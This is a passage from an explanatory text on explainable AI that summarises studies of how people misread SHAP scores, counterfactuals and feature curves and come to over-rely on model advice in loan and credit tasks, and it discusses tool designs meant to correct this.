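*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did test this. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore the advice with a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The first chatbot offered menus, the second also compared the model's reasons with the factors the participant had named, and the third used GPT-4 and accepted any question. All four tools could show SHAP scores and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. They also let participants enter different figures and see the result, which Elena could not do.

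| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Comparing chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time spent (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The tools did not significantly change overall accuracy. They made people more willing to switch to the model's answer, which helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. People with the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned their own correct answers most often, significantly more than those with the dashboard. He and colleagues added that chatbot as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, but the other three tools had a similar effect. The comparing chatbot, which was meant to make people think more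 critically, protected them from the model's mistakes no better than the dashboard did.

He and colleagues write in their summary that conversation can improve understanding, but their own test did not support this. The factors participants named also matched the model's SHAP ranking significantly less well in the GPT-4 group than in the other groups with tools. A fluent conversation may have made the advice more convincing without teaching people much about the model.

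### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

Even when a tool computes every answer correctly, users can form false beliefs by reading more into an explanation than it contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how this happens. They trained a small neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit and interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning.

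The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time. The first gave each feature's SHAP score. The second, a counterfactual explanation, gave the smallest changes that would lead to a better outcome. The third used a curve for each feature to show how the score would change if only that feature varied. For each explanation, the interviewees had to answer four questions. None of the explanations had enough information to answer all four, but they rarely noticed this. The table shows how many of the nine interviewees worked out an answer that the explanation did not support.

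| Question | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did a feature's current value help or hurt? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

One interviewee concluded from three features' negative scores that their values were too low and should increase. SHAP scores can't show whether a value should rise or fall, as the earlier example of two lending models with the same score illustrates. Another interviewee took the feature with the steepest curve to be the most important. But in a linear model with independent features, a feature with a steep line gets a SHAP score of zero if the applicant's value is average.

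Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they leave out details that people need to read them correctly. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help, even though together they contained every answer. People often settled on one explanation and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question didn't reliably correct misunderstandings either. One interviewee read the feature importance scores and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but hadn't pointed out the earlier mistake.

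The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this step. When a user asks a question, a language model checks it against notes on what the on-screen explanation shows, how the method works and what it can't support. If the question goes beyond those limits, the chatbot explains why and supplies an explanation that can answer it. For example, a user looking at the curves might ask which feature mattered most. The chatbot would reply that a curve shows the effect of varying one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score, and would then show the SHAP scores.

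In an online study, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or curves. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it, some had a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and the rest had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

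| Correct responses | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and suitable explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP scores, six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Each increase from left to right was statistically significant. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60%, so people might have improved just by becoming more doubtful about everything. This is unlikely for the SHAP scores, because accuracy on the four answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%. Combining these figures with those for the unanswerable questions gives totals of 44.3% and 71.6%, not the reported 49.3% and 76.0%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the gain is about 27 points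 either way.

No group in the online study received a suitable explanation without also being told the limits of the first one. Xuan and colleagues left out such a group because that approach had failed in the interviews, but nine interviews can't show how much stating the limits improves understanding. The study also used tabular data, not image maps, and it tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they made better decisions. Elena might learn that her list doesn't show what would raise her score and still be unable to tell whether the bank was right to refuse her.

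### Why access can fail and what help users need

Even with full access, people have to choose a test that could prove them wrong. Suppose a tool lets a user delete any words from the four-word review, but shows only whether the model still calls it positive. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, including the empty one. The user expects a positive verdict exactly when "great" or "thanks" remains, and the model's verdict matches in 14 cases, all except "Monday" and "service Monday". Five different combinations picked at random would miss both exceptions 46% of the time. A user who mainly tries combinations that include "great" or "thanks" would miss them more often.

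Software could run all 16 tests and show the user the surprising ones, but it would have to ask for the user's predictions first. Asking for predictions might also reduce overconfidence, since Chromik and colleagues' online participants became significantly less sure of their understanding only when they saw how poorly they had predicted the model. The comparing chatbot in the loan experiment asked people which factors they had used, but not what they expected the model to do.

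With more inputs, there are soon too many combinations for people to examine. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend offering fewer options and allowing only one edit at a time. Single edits make each effect easier to see, but they can mislead when features interact. For example, the earlier model needed only one of "great" and "thanks", so changing either word alone would suggest that neither mattered. A tool that starts with single edits should therefore suggest pairs of edits afterward.

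To decide whether to accept an answer, users also need to know how often the model is wrong in similar cases. They can't learn this by editing one case, because a model can respond to every edit as they expect and still be wrong. Someone has to compare past predictions with known outcomes, as TalkToModel did for the group of 53 patients. The tools He and colleagues tested gave people five ways to explore a prediction, but none showed where the model tended to make mistakes.
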